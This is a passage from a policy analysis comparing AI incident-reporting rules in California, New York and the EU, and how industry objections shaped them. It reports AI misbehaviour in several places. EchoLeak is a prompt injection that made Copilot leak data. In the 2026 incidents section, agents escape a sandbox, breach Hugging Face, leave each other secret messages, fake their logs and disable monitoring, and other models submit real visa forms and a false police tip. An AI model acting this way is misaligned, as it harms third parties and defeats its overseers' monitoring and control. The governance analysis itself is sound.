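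The Commission's questions about who suffered harm focus mainly on users, while the OECD's cover more groups, such as children, trade unions and businesses. In the invented case, the logistics company never used the agent, so a form that covered only users would have no place to record the main victim. This gap will matter more as companies release more agents, because agents act on other people's systems.

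The Commission first asks two open questions about the cause, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and asks for the definitive root cause only in the final report. The OECD offers categories from the start. A reporter can mark the system as a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose labels such as overreliance, intentional misuse or human error, and then expand on failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

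For general-purpose models, Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers to report possible corrective measures. The third draft of the Code of Practice, as quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, committed signatories to report a root-cause analysis and the chain of events that led to the incident, as far as they could reconstruct it. In the invented case, the chain of events runs from the misconfigured gateway to the leaked password, the login and the copied files. A root-cause analysis would also have to explain why nobody noticed the open gateway and why the agent went through it. Ezell and colleagues objected in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

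The table compares the forms and proposals on six kinds of information. The entries for the Commission, the OECD and CSET are based on Sidhu and colleagues, who also drafted their own template. A dash means that the researchers describing the form give no detail on that item.

| Form or proposal | Model version | Harm severity | Number affected | Cause | Logs | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
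| California, SB 53 | No field | No field | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| European Commission template | Software and firmware versions | Yes | Focuses on users | Open questions first, root cause in the final report | – | – |
| EU Article 55, with the Code's third draft | – | – | – | Chain of events and root-cause analysis | – | Possible corrective measures |
| OECD framework | – | Yes | Types of group affected | Categories, with room to expand | – | – |
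| CSET proposal | Through model and system cards | Yes, with frequency and whether the harm can be remedied | People and organisations affected | Categories | – | – |
| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Required | Type of harm required, no severity scale | Optional, with users and non-users separate | Required, as categories and as text | No field | No field |
| Proposal for agents by Ezell and colleagues | Exact version | – | – | – | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | – |

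### What investigators need when an agent fails

EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why investigators want logs. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public notices that the software around the model had failed to filter the malicious input and the harmful output. The notices did not let them determine whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures may need different fixes. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning to distinguish them, although that reasoning does not always match the process that produced the model's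 actions.

Complete logs also contain users' private messages and companies' trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues would divide the evidence. The report itself would include:

- the exact version of the model and of the system around it;
- non-sensitive settings that investigators need to rerun the episode;
- a description of each tool, its version and the actions it allowed;
- the parts of the logs that reveal nothing sensitive, or redacted copies.

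The developer would keep the full logs, the record of changes to the model and its software, and the details of each interaction with a tool. Investigators could request these if the incident was serious enough. In the worst cases, the developer would also give them secure access to the model.

Most existing forms lack even a standard field for the model's version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 forms from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Most of the 12 are for outsiders reporting a flaw to a company or a database, and the audit did not cover California's form or the Commission's. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but the longest did not collect the widest range of information. It came from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and its 53 fields covered 19 kinds of information, while the OECD form's 29 fields covered 21.

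Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. A person might use the same model on its developer's website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Most of the forms either had a field only for the model's name or left everything else to an open text box.

Incident reports need more fields for agents than for chatbots because an agent incident can unfold over many steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list 17 things to record when an attacker compromises an agent. Several of these pair what the design allowed with what happened. For example, an agent may have had access to twenty tools and used two. Its designers may have intended a person to approve every change to a program, while the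 agent ran for hours unsupervised. If a form records only the design, the agent will look safer than it was.

The list also includes everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, because an attacker can plant an instruction there long before it takes effect. It covers the chain of delegation, meaning which person or agent started the task and who passed it on. It also includes the authentication tokens the agent used, and anyone who read a report containing a token that still worked could log in with it. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish what a company should log from what it should disclose, but they don't settle which information belongs in each category. The list rests on expert opinion, and nobody has yet shown that companies could fill in all 17 items after a real incident.

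### Fixed categories and free text

Suppose a form offers four possible causes: data, model, system and user behaviour. The answers would be easy to count, but many failures with little in common would be grouped together. The break-in at the logistics company, for example, would probably count as a system issue because of the misconfigured gateway. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two crashes involving the same automated vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the vehicle misidentified a stop sign. Coarse categories would treat them as the same kind of accident, even though engineers would have to fix different things.

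Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme designed around the AI methods in use before the transformer (the design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other". An authority can add new categories, but each revision makes it harder to compare incidents reported before and after it.

Free text stays useful longer, because analysts can use it to answer questions that came up after the reports were written. If researchers in 2030 wanted to know how often agents had used leaked passwords, they could search descriptions from 2027, even if the forms had no box for it. But reporters may leave out details that the form doesn't ask for. If leaked passwords played a part in 40 of 100 incidents and reporters mentioned them in half of those, the search would find only 20. A box with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown" would avoid this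 undercount, but only if the form's designers had thought to include it.

To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative text, which can reveal secrets, and use categories broad enough for each to contain several reports. Having many categories can also identify a company. Five questions with four possible answers each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If 50 incidents fell at random across these combinations, about 95% of them would be alone in their combination, and anyone who knew a few facts about an incident could find it in the data. Real incidents cluster, so the true share would be lower. The problem is still worst for laws with high thresholds, which produce few reports.

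Much of this conflict disappears if an authority collects narratives for its own investigators and publishes only counts. The template by Sidhu and colleagues is compatible with this because reporters must both describe the suspected causes in words and tick boxes for them. Analysts can add finer categories to the stored reports later.

Longpre and colleagues tried to make a detailed reporting form less of a burden. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Later questions appear only if they are relevant, and only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. Security researchers tested early versions on flaws they had found, and the designers fixed the confusing terms and missing "unknown" options they pointed out. There is no evidence yet that the form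 leads to more reports or faster repairs. It is meant to help organisations share information, so it does not produce reports in the format a particular regulator requires.

### Short first reports and fuller later ones

A company that had to explain an incident's cause within days would often have to guess. Staged reporting deals with this problem better than a shorter form does, because the company can leave a field blank at first and fill it in later, so the authority still gets the information.

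In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, the company marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the authority gives the incident a number that links them. The company also marks dates, the number of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown, so that analysts don't treat an early estimate as an established fact. In the invented case, the developer could name the model, describe the break-in and list the gateway as a suspected factor within days. It could leave the amount of damage as "unknown" until the logistics company had finished cleaning up.

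Even simple fields need definitions. The Commission has a field for an incident's end date, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission does not define the term. The developer might give the day it closed the gateway, while the logistics company might give the day it finished repairs. If companies chose differently, the incident durations they reported would not be comparable.

California's version of staged reporting is weak. A developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report", but does not have to. If it later finds out that it had ignored a warning, it has an obvious reason to leave the first report unchanged. Signatories to the EU's Code, by contrast, have committed to regular updates and a final report.

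Staged reports also complicate statistics. If the authority cannot link an initial report to its follow-ups, it may count one incident several times. Recent incidents will have less complete reports than older ones. At the start of 2029, for example, an analyst might find more "unknown" causes for incidents in 2028 than in 2027 only because companies had not finished investigating. The analyst can avoid this by comparing reports at the same age, for example by using only what each company had reported within 60 days.

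A company can file a fuller report later only if it still has the evidence. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually, and that the Act does not specify which details of tool use or memory the logs must contain. Outside the high-risk category, companies may delete logs much sooner. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage. If a failure went unnoticed for 72 days, as Anthropic's false tip to the police did, a company that kept logs for only 30 days would no longer have the logs of that failure. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping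 logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from users' accounts.

### Who may read the reports

In California, developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a secure portal, according to the Office of Emergency Services' web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The statute exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act (text on Counsel Stack), so journalists and researchers cannot use that Act to obtain them. It is unclear what consequences the reports will have, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

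The Office or the state's Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The provision does not mention victims or other developers, so the logistics company would have no right under it to see the report on its own break-in, and a rival developer with the same faulty gateway would have no right to a warning.

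There are good reasons for some secrecy. Attackers could use a detailed report to exploit a flaw before the developer has fixed it, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies may report less if they fear exposing their intellectual property. They also warn that someone might attack a company in order to trigger a legal duty to disclose confidential information. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a developer described an incident fairly or whether officials acted on it.

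### What California's yearly summary could show

From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The public will probably be able to read the report, since the State of California's schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a link to each year's report.

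If the Office publishes totals from its four compulsory fields, outsiders could work out the number of incidents, the number in each legal category, the share that involved internal use, and perhaps when they happened. They could not tell from these fields whether the same cause kept recurring or whether the harm was getting worse.

Suppose the summaries show four incidents in one year and eight in the next. In the notation introduced earlier, *N*₂ / *N*₁ = 2. If developers reported the same share of incidents in both years and use of their models tripled, the harm per unit of use changed by a factor of

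*r*₂ / *r*₁ = 2 / 3

so the models became a third safer by this measure, even though the count doubled. An outsider would have to find the figures for use elsewhere, because the law does not require developers to include them in incident reports. Anonymity would also prevent the outsider from dividing each company's incidents by that company's own use. Chance matters too with numbers this small. If twelve incidents fell at random across two equally risky years, the second year would have eight or more of them about 19% of the time.

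The Office's review process could also change the count. The Office must review developers' reports, but it may choose which reports from the public to review, and the summary covers only incidents it has reviewed. If more staff let it review more of the public's reports one year, the total could rise without any change in the models. An incident in December might also appear in the following year's total if the Office had not reviewed it before writing the summary.

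Conversely, California's total could fall if several large developers switched to federal reporting, even if their models failed as often as before. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then comply with SB 53 by declaring that it will follow the federal standard, which need not require any report to California. A developer that made this declaration and then failed to meet the standard would violate California's law, even if the standard came from voluntary guidance.

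With so few frontier developers, removing the companies' names may not keep them anonymous. If a summary listed three cases of deception during internal use, a company that had reported two of them would know that another company had reported the third. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could submit carefully crafted reports and combine them with published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. The Office could prevent this by merging categories until each contained several companies' incidents, but in a year with few incidents that might leave only the total.

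## Whether industry objections changed the rules

Industry objections helped narrow California's reporting duty before it became law, according to the legislative committee that handled the bill. New York then replaced its own broader definition with California's. Both states also widened the duty in some ways. In the EU, the clearest change has been a delay.

If a company asks for a change and lawmakers then make it, that is only weak evidence of industry influence, because they may have had their own reasons. The evidence is stronger if the legislature gives the company's objection as its reason. Proving that the change would not otherwise have happened would require ruling out every other explanation, such as cost or the risk of a veto, which is rarely possible from public documents.

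### California's edits between July and September 2025

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed SB 53 for hearings on 16 July and 11 September 2025. The July analysis covers the 8 July text and the amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to. The September analysis covers the 5 September text, whose reporting rules Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law later that month.

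| Provision | Text of 8 July | Amendments of 16 July | Text of 5 September | Change since 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 | Wider |
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft | Reportable without any harm | Same | Only if it results in death or injury | Narrower |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Same in substance | Only if it causes death or injury | Narrower |
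| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Same | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Narrower |
| A model reaching a danger threshold set by its developer | Not reportable | Reportable the first time | Not reportable | None |
| Companies that must report | Developers above 10^26 operations | Only those with revenue above $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations | None |
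| Separate notice of imminent danger | None | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Wider |
| Fields in the report | Three | Three | Four, including internal use | Wider |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | Neutral |
| Yearly summary of incidents | None | Required | Required | Wider |

The injury requirements were a late concession, but the exemption for tests designed to elicit deception was already in the text of 8 July. Under that text, a developer would have had 15 days from discovery to report the theft of its model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. By September, it had to report a theft only if somebody died or was hurt as a result.

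California's July text covered loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property" and set no minimum amount. In the hypothetical case of the escaped agent, the logistics company spent several days cleaning up its servers, so the developer would probably have had to report the break-in under that text. The enacted law is narrower, and the developer probably wouldn't have to report the break-in because nobody was hurt.

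The edits that widened the duty have less effect on the number of reports. The lower casualty threshold adds disasters with 51 to 100 victims, which are very rare. The injury requirements exclude events without victims, which made up 82% of reported incidents in the hospital study mentioned earlier. The 24-hour notice speeds up warnings about dangerous incidents but makes no new type of event reportable.

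The rule on who must report changed twice. The July amendments would have exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less. The September text no longer exempted them from reporting, but under it only "large frontier developers", which have revenue above $500 million, can be fined. A smaller developer therefore must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

### What the trade groups asked for and what they got

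In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups sent the committee a long list of objections, and several later edits closely match it. The groups complained that the definition of catastrophic risk covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and the September text covers only single incidents. They wanted the definition to exclude publicly available data and "nonmaterial contribution", and the September text exempts both. They also objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered. Wiener removed that power and had the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the Legislature instead.

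Other requests failed. The groups asked for a flexible deadline, since a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the deadline did not change. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations before a fine. The July amendments had offered 30 days for the least serious violations, but the September text offered none. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. But the July amendments had set much lower limits for violations, such as a late report, that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A developer would have faced at most $10,000 for breaking the rule unknowingly and $100,000 for doing so knowingly. The September text replaced these limits with a general instruction to match the fine to the severity of the violation.

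The committee's September analysis is better evidence than the trade groups' letters that industry objections led to the injury requirements. Staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and their examples include the most important narrowing of the duty, which limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The trade groups wanted California to "eliminate vague triggers" and to focus on "actual risks and harms", but in the letters that the committee reproduced, they did not ask the state to exempt thefts of model weights that injured nobody.

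Wiener had reason to write a cautious bill even if no trade group had complained, because Newsom had vetoed his previous AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. But the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto doesn't account for the injury requirements. A passage from it quoted in the July analysis praises reporting systems in other fields for bringing in near misses and "other unforeseen hazards", which is an argument for a lower threshold. If the edits were meant to win over the bill's opponents, they mostly failed, since the main trade groups still opposed the September text or demanded further amendments. The committee cautioned, however, that some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

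The change of recipient has other plausible explanations. In July, committee staff had asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the Attorney General's department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out the bill, and said it could not absorb the cost. The Office of Emergency Services already housed the state's cybersecurity centre. Neither committee gives industry objections as the reason for the change.

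### How New York adopted California's threshold

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled its own text. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill would have required developers to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

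The original bill's list of safety incidents was broad. In National Law Review's summary, it included the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of model weights", unauthorised use of a model, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Such an event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The developer in the invented case might have had to report the escape as a failure of controls, although it could have argued that a few copied files were not evidence of such a risk.

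Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite it. The amended law covers the same four kinds of incident as California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the item on deception applies to a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the Frontier Developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". It has the same conditions as California's. The amended reporting clause, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, also requires reports to include the same four fields as California's, up from three in the original bill.

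Some descriptions of the law combine its two versions. The National Law Review article, for example, lists the original triggers next to the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which Hochul's changes added. A reader could wrongly conclude that a theft of model weights is still reportable in New York even if it harms nobody.

It is also unclear when the 72 hours begin. In the memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul counts them from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must report whenever they "reasonably believe" one has occurred. If the invented break-in had injured someone, it would have met the threshold. The report would then be due on 23 March if the logistics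 company's complaint on 20 March gave the developer a reasonable belief, or on 5 April if the developer first had to confirm the agent's involvement.

The amendments widened New York's duty in some ways. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the original bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final law follows California on which models it covers. Developers must report incidents whatever their revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The same article mentions two limits that California's law lacks: New York exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. New York also kept its shorter deadline, which Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes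 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists among the law's marked departures from California's.

The evidence of industry influence is weaker in New York than in California. Hochul called the changes "certain clarifications", and *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes their effect as bringing the two laws closer together. Neither description shows whether companies asked for a higher threshold. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) explains that Hochul often uses agreements on such changes to sign a bill she might otherwise veto. This private bargaining leaves less of a public record than California's hearings do. But New York did adopt California's definition, including the injury requirements that Wiener had added to answer industry objections in California.

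### Delay in Europe

In the EU, the main change has been a delay. The Omnibus of 2026, a law amending several digital rules, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The delay does not change the definition of a serious incident or the deadlines in Article 73. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports until the rules for those systems apply. Regulators will therefore have no baseline from the first 16 months in which they had expected reports.

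The delay is poor evidence that lawmakers accepted objections to incident reporting in particular, because it covers every major duty for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A company might want more time for any of these.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 could still change the duty, without any change to the Act, by interpreting its terms. In the consultation on the September 2025 draft, companies could ask for a narrower reading of "indirectly". If the final guidance dropped the example of the doctor misled by a faulty scan reading, many failures of systems that only give advice would no longer be reportable.

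The final Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, kept the most demanding commitments from the third draft, which were to reconstruct the chain of events in an incident and analyse its root cause. But a company that finds the Code too demanding can decline to sign it.

### The objections and the replies

Companies have reasonable objections to reporting duties, but some of them apply to a broader law than the ones California and New York passed.

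If a frontier model contributed to a death in Europe, its developer might have to report it to California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours and the EU's AI Office within 10 days. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, warning about the costs of fragmented regulation and asking that state rules match federal and international ones. The September text of SB 53 added a clause, absent from the July text, that lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead. No one has publicly said that the request caused the change.

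How much work duplicate reports take depends mostly on how much the rules differ. California and New York ask the same four questions about the same four kinds of incident, so a developer can send both states nearly the same text. The EU has different thresholds and asks for more, so the developer's lawyers have to assess each incident again. Governments could reduce this work without requiring fewer reports by agreeing on common forms and definitions.

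Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued that SB 53 would burden startups with planning for speculative risks. It also criticised a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was in neither the July nor the September text. The bill's sponsors replied that only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more train models with over 10^26 operations. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected instead that the bill focused on large developers even though small ones can build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The Legislature could not satisfy both objections, since a law that covered small developers of risky models would impose costs on the firms that Chamber of Progress wanted to protect.

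The trade groups compared publishing a developer's security practices to putting a bank's camera locations and guard schedules online. That is a serious objection to detailed public safety plans, but a weaker one to SB 53's incident reports, which are confidential and need to contain only four items. The groups also warned that criminals or foreign governments might break into the state's files. More detailed reports would increase this risk, so it matters more for proposals that would have developers submit logs and tool records. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting developers keep the most sensitive evidence until an investigator requests it, which would reduce the risk without losing the evidence.

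A company that reports its own failure to a regulator may give evidence against itself. The trade groups added that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error would punish companies acting in good faith. For a large frontier developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and the fine must reflect the severity of the violation. The concern about self-incrimination is better supported, because people disclose less when they expect punishment. New York has tried to address part of it. According to Berman and Oberfield, Hochul's changes let a company state in its report which circumstances it controlled and which a third party controlled.

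Many firms modify or build on another company's model, and the original developer may have no access to their systems. The trade groups argued that the developer could not realistically report incidents in those systems. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that never hears of an incident has not missed the deadline. But if a customer sends an incomplete complaint and refuses to share its logs, the developer has to decide whether the incident qualifies without the evidence it needs. A separate duty on the customer would solve this better than an exemption for the developer, because with an exemption alone nobody would have to report.

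The trade groups were right that 15 days may not be enough to find the cause of an incident. But developers don't have to give the cause on California's form, and they can amend their reports later. The deadline is harder to meet when a developer must investigate to tell whether an event is reportable. To report deception, for example, it must judge whether the model's behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The September amendments added that condition, which narrowed the reporting duty but also made it harder to apply quickly.

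Under the July text, a developer might have had to report that an employee had opened a file of model weights without permission. Hundreds of such trivial reports could distract officials from a real theft. But the Legislature could have limited the duty to serious breaches, as the EU's Code does, without requiring an injury.

The few figures available suggest that California could have handled more reports than the enacted law is likely to produce. Four companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, a pace of about 100 a year. The Attorney General's department had planned to hire eight staff, who would each have handled about a dozen reports a year at that pace. Their load would have been heavier in practice, because a legal duty would probably bring in incidents that companies now keep private, and the staff would have had other work.

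The objection that reports would flood officials is much stronger against a duty to report every near miss. The highest estimate from other fields is 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that rate, 50 harmful AI events a year would come with 15,000 near misses. Officials could not investigate each one, but they could ask companies for yearly counts of near misses and full reports only on the most serious.

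Industry was divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported the September version and told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It argued that without a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If large developers already follow these practices, the objection about cost has little force for them, since a company that already tracks its incidents spends little on reporting them to the state. Anthropic's account also suggests that the law requires little that leading developers weren't already doing.

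### Attempts to override the states

A federal law could reduce reporting more than any edit to a state's definition, because it could remove the state duty to report altogether. Supporters of one national rule argue that an AI model sold across the country should not have to meet fifty sets of requirements. California accepted the same reasoning within its borders when SB 53 barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists that provision among the changes made to address opposition concerns.

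When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, President Trump was trying to use an executive order to replace state AI rules with a national policy. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot by itself repeal a state law. Congress can override state law, and the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have blocked for three years any state laws on how companies build AI models.

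Anthropic told the committee in a letter that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Even AI companies that want one national rule can therefore support state duties until it exists. If Congress overrode the states before creating a federal duty, the authorities would receive no mandatory reports in the meantime and could not recover the missing reports later.

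### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. It said in a statement that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Sources disagree on whether this reversed OpenAI's earlier position. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI calls the new position a change of emphasis, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not mention the bill by name. The California Senate Rules Committee did not list OpenAI among the bill's opponents in September 2025, but that doesn't prove the company was neutral, since it could have lobbied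 without registering a formal position. The safest description is that OpenAI argued against a patchwork of state rules in 2025 and asked for one of those rules to become stricter in 2026.

The two positions are compatible. In 2026, OpenAI began promoting what it calls reverse federalism, in which states adopt matching protections that later form the basis for a national standard. A stricter SB 53 would fit that plan if other states copied it, as New York had already done with much of the original.

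OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want stricter rules. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused costly delays to its research. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told him that large companies may be able to absorb such costs more easily than their competitors. If every developer had to meet the same standard, OpenAI's spending on safeguards would no longer put it at a disadvantage, and smaller rivals might struggle. These commercial reasons do not make the proposal a bad one, but OpenAI's support is not evidence that the cost would be small for everyone.

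The proposal would change reporting less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development and monitoring during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as models breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. Press accounts of its statement do not mention any request that California remove the injury requirements. The developer in the hypothetical case would have to watch its agent more closely and would probably notice the escape sooner, but it still might not have to report it.

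With better monitoring, developers would also discover and report a larger share of the incidents that the law already covers, especially cases of models deceiving them during internal use. California's yearly total could then rise even if the models had become no more dangerous.

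## How the incidents of 2026 fared under the rules

In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, submitted forms on government websites and sent the police a false tip. California officials concluded that the best known of these incidents fell below the state's reporting threshold, and most of the others seem to as well. The public heard about the incidents because companies chose to disclose them, victims noticed them or outside researchers found them.

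### The Hugging Face breach and California's definition

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. A large group of agents got out, apparently to look for the test's answers, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests.

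Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach clearly falls outside most parts of the law's definition of a reportable incident.

The provisions on model weights and on loss of control both require a death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. OpenAI lost control of its agents, so the breach fell outside the loss-of-control provision only because it killed or injured no one. Under the July 2025 text, which also covered financial damage, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach, because investigating and repairing an intrusion costs the victim money.

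The provision on catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what the agents did. But the breach fell far short of the provision's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in property damage.

SB 53's deception provision is the only one that might have required OpenAI to report the incident. METR, a non-profit that investigated the breach, found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs could count as deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring. The statute exempts deception only in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. Mission Local describes the exemption more broadly, as covering any incident during an evaluation. The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. One could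 argue that it did, because agents that forge their logs during an attack are much harder to stop, or that it did not, because agents hunting for test answers are a long way from causing a catastrophe.

Snow spoke before METR's findings came out in late August. His office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. That leaves open whether it covered the faked logs.

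A later case may fit the deception provision better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If that happened outside a test designed to look for it, OpenAI would have had to judge whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because SB 53 keeps reports confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

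### What notifying the EU set in motion

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, as Zaheed Kara notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to notify California, its home state. If OpenAI sent the EU notice as an initial report under the Code of Practice, the Code also committed the company to regular updates and a final report.

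The notice did not trigger an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share what it learned with other developers. Kara points out that the EU's rules require neither.

OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but limited what they could examine. Their investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would need all three assessments to decide whether OpenAI could safely resume testing.

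### Visa forms and a false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases in which its models had acted on outside websites in ways the company had not intended. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but could not use it, so it found the real form online and submitted that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats this as the episode in which 20 incomplete visa applications reached the State Department. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026) is more cautious, noting that Anthropic did not name the agency and that the State Department supplied the visa figures separately.

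The visa applications meet none of California's four provisions. They involved no theft of weights, no injury, no catastrophe and, as far as anyone has reported, no deception of Anthropic. They would not count as a serious incident in the EU either, because the department processed none of them. The federal guidance on control incidents, which came out a week after Anthropic's disclosure, fits the case much better. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident because the model crossed from a practice environment into a live government service. A company that disagreed would probably argue that 20 unprocessed forms are not a "significant" action.

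The police tip is harder to classify. The Pulse of NH reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone matching the description nearby. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

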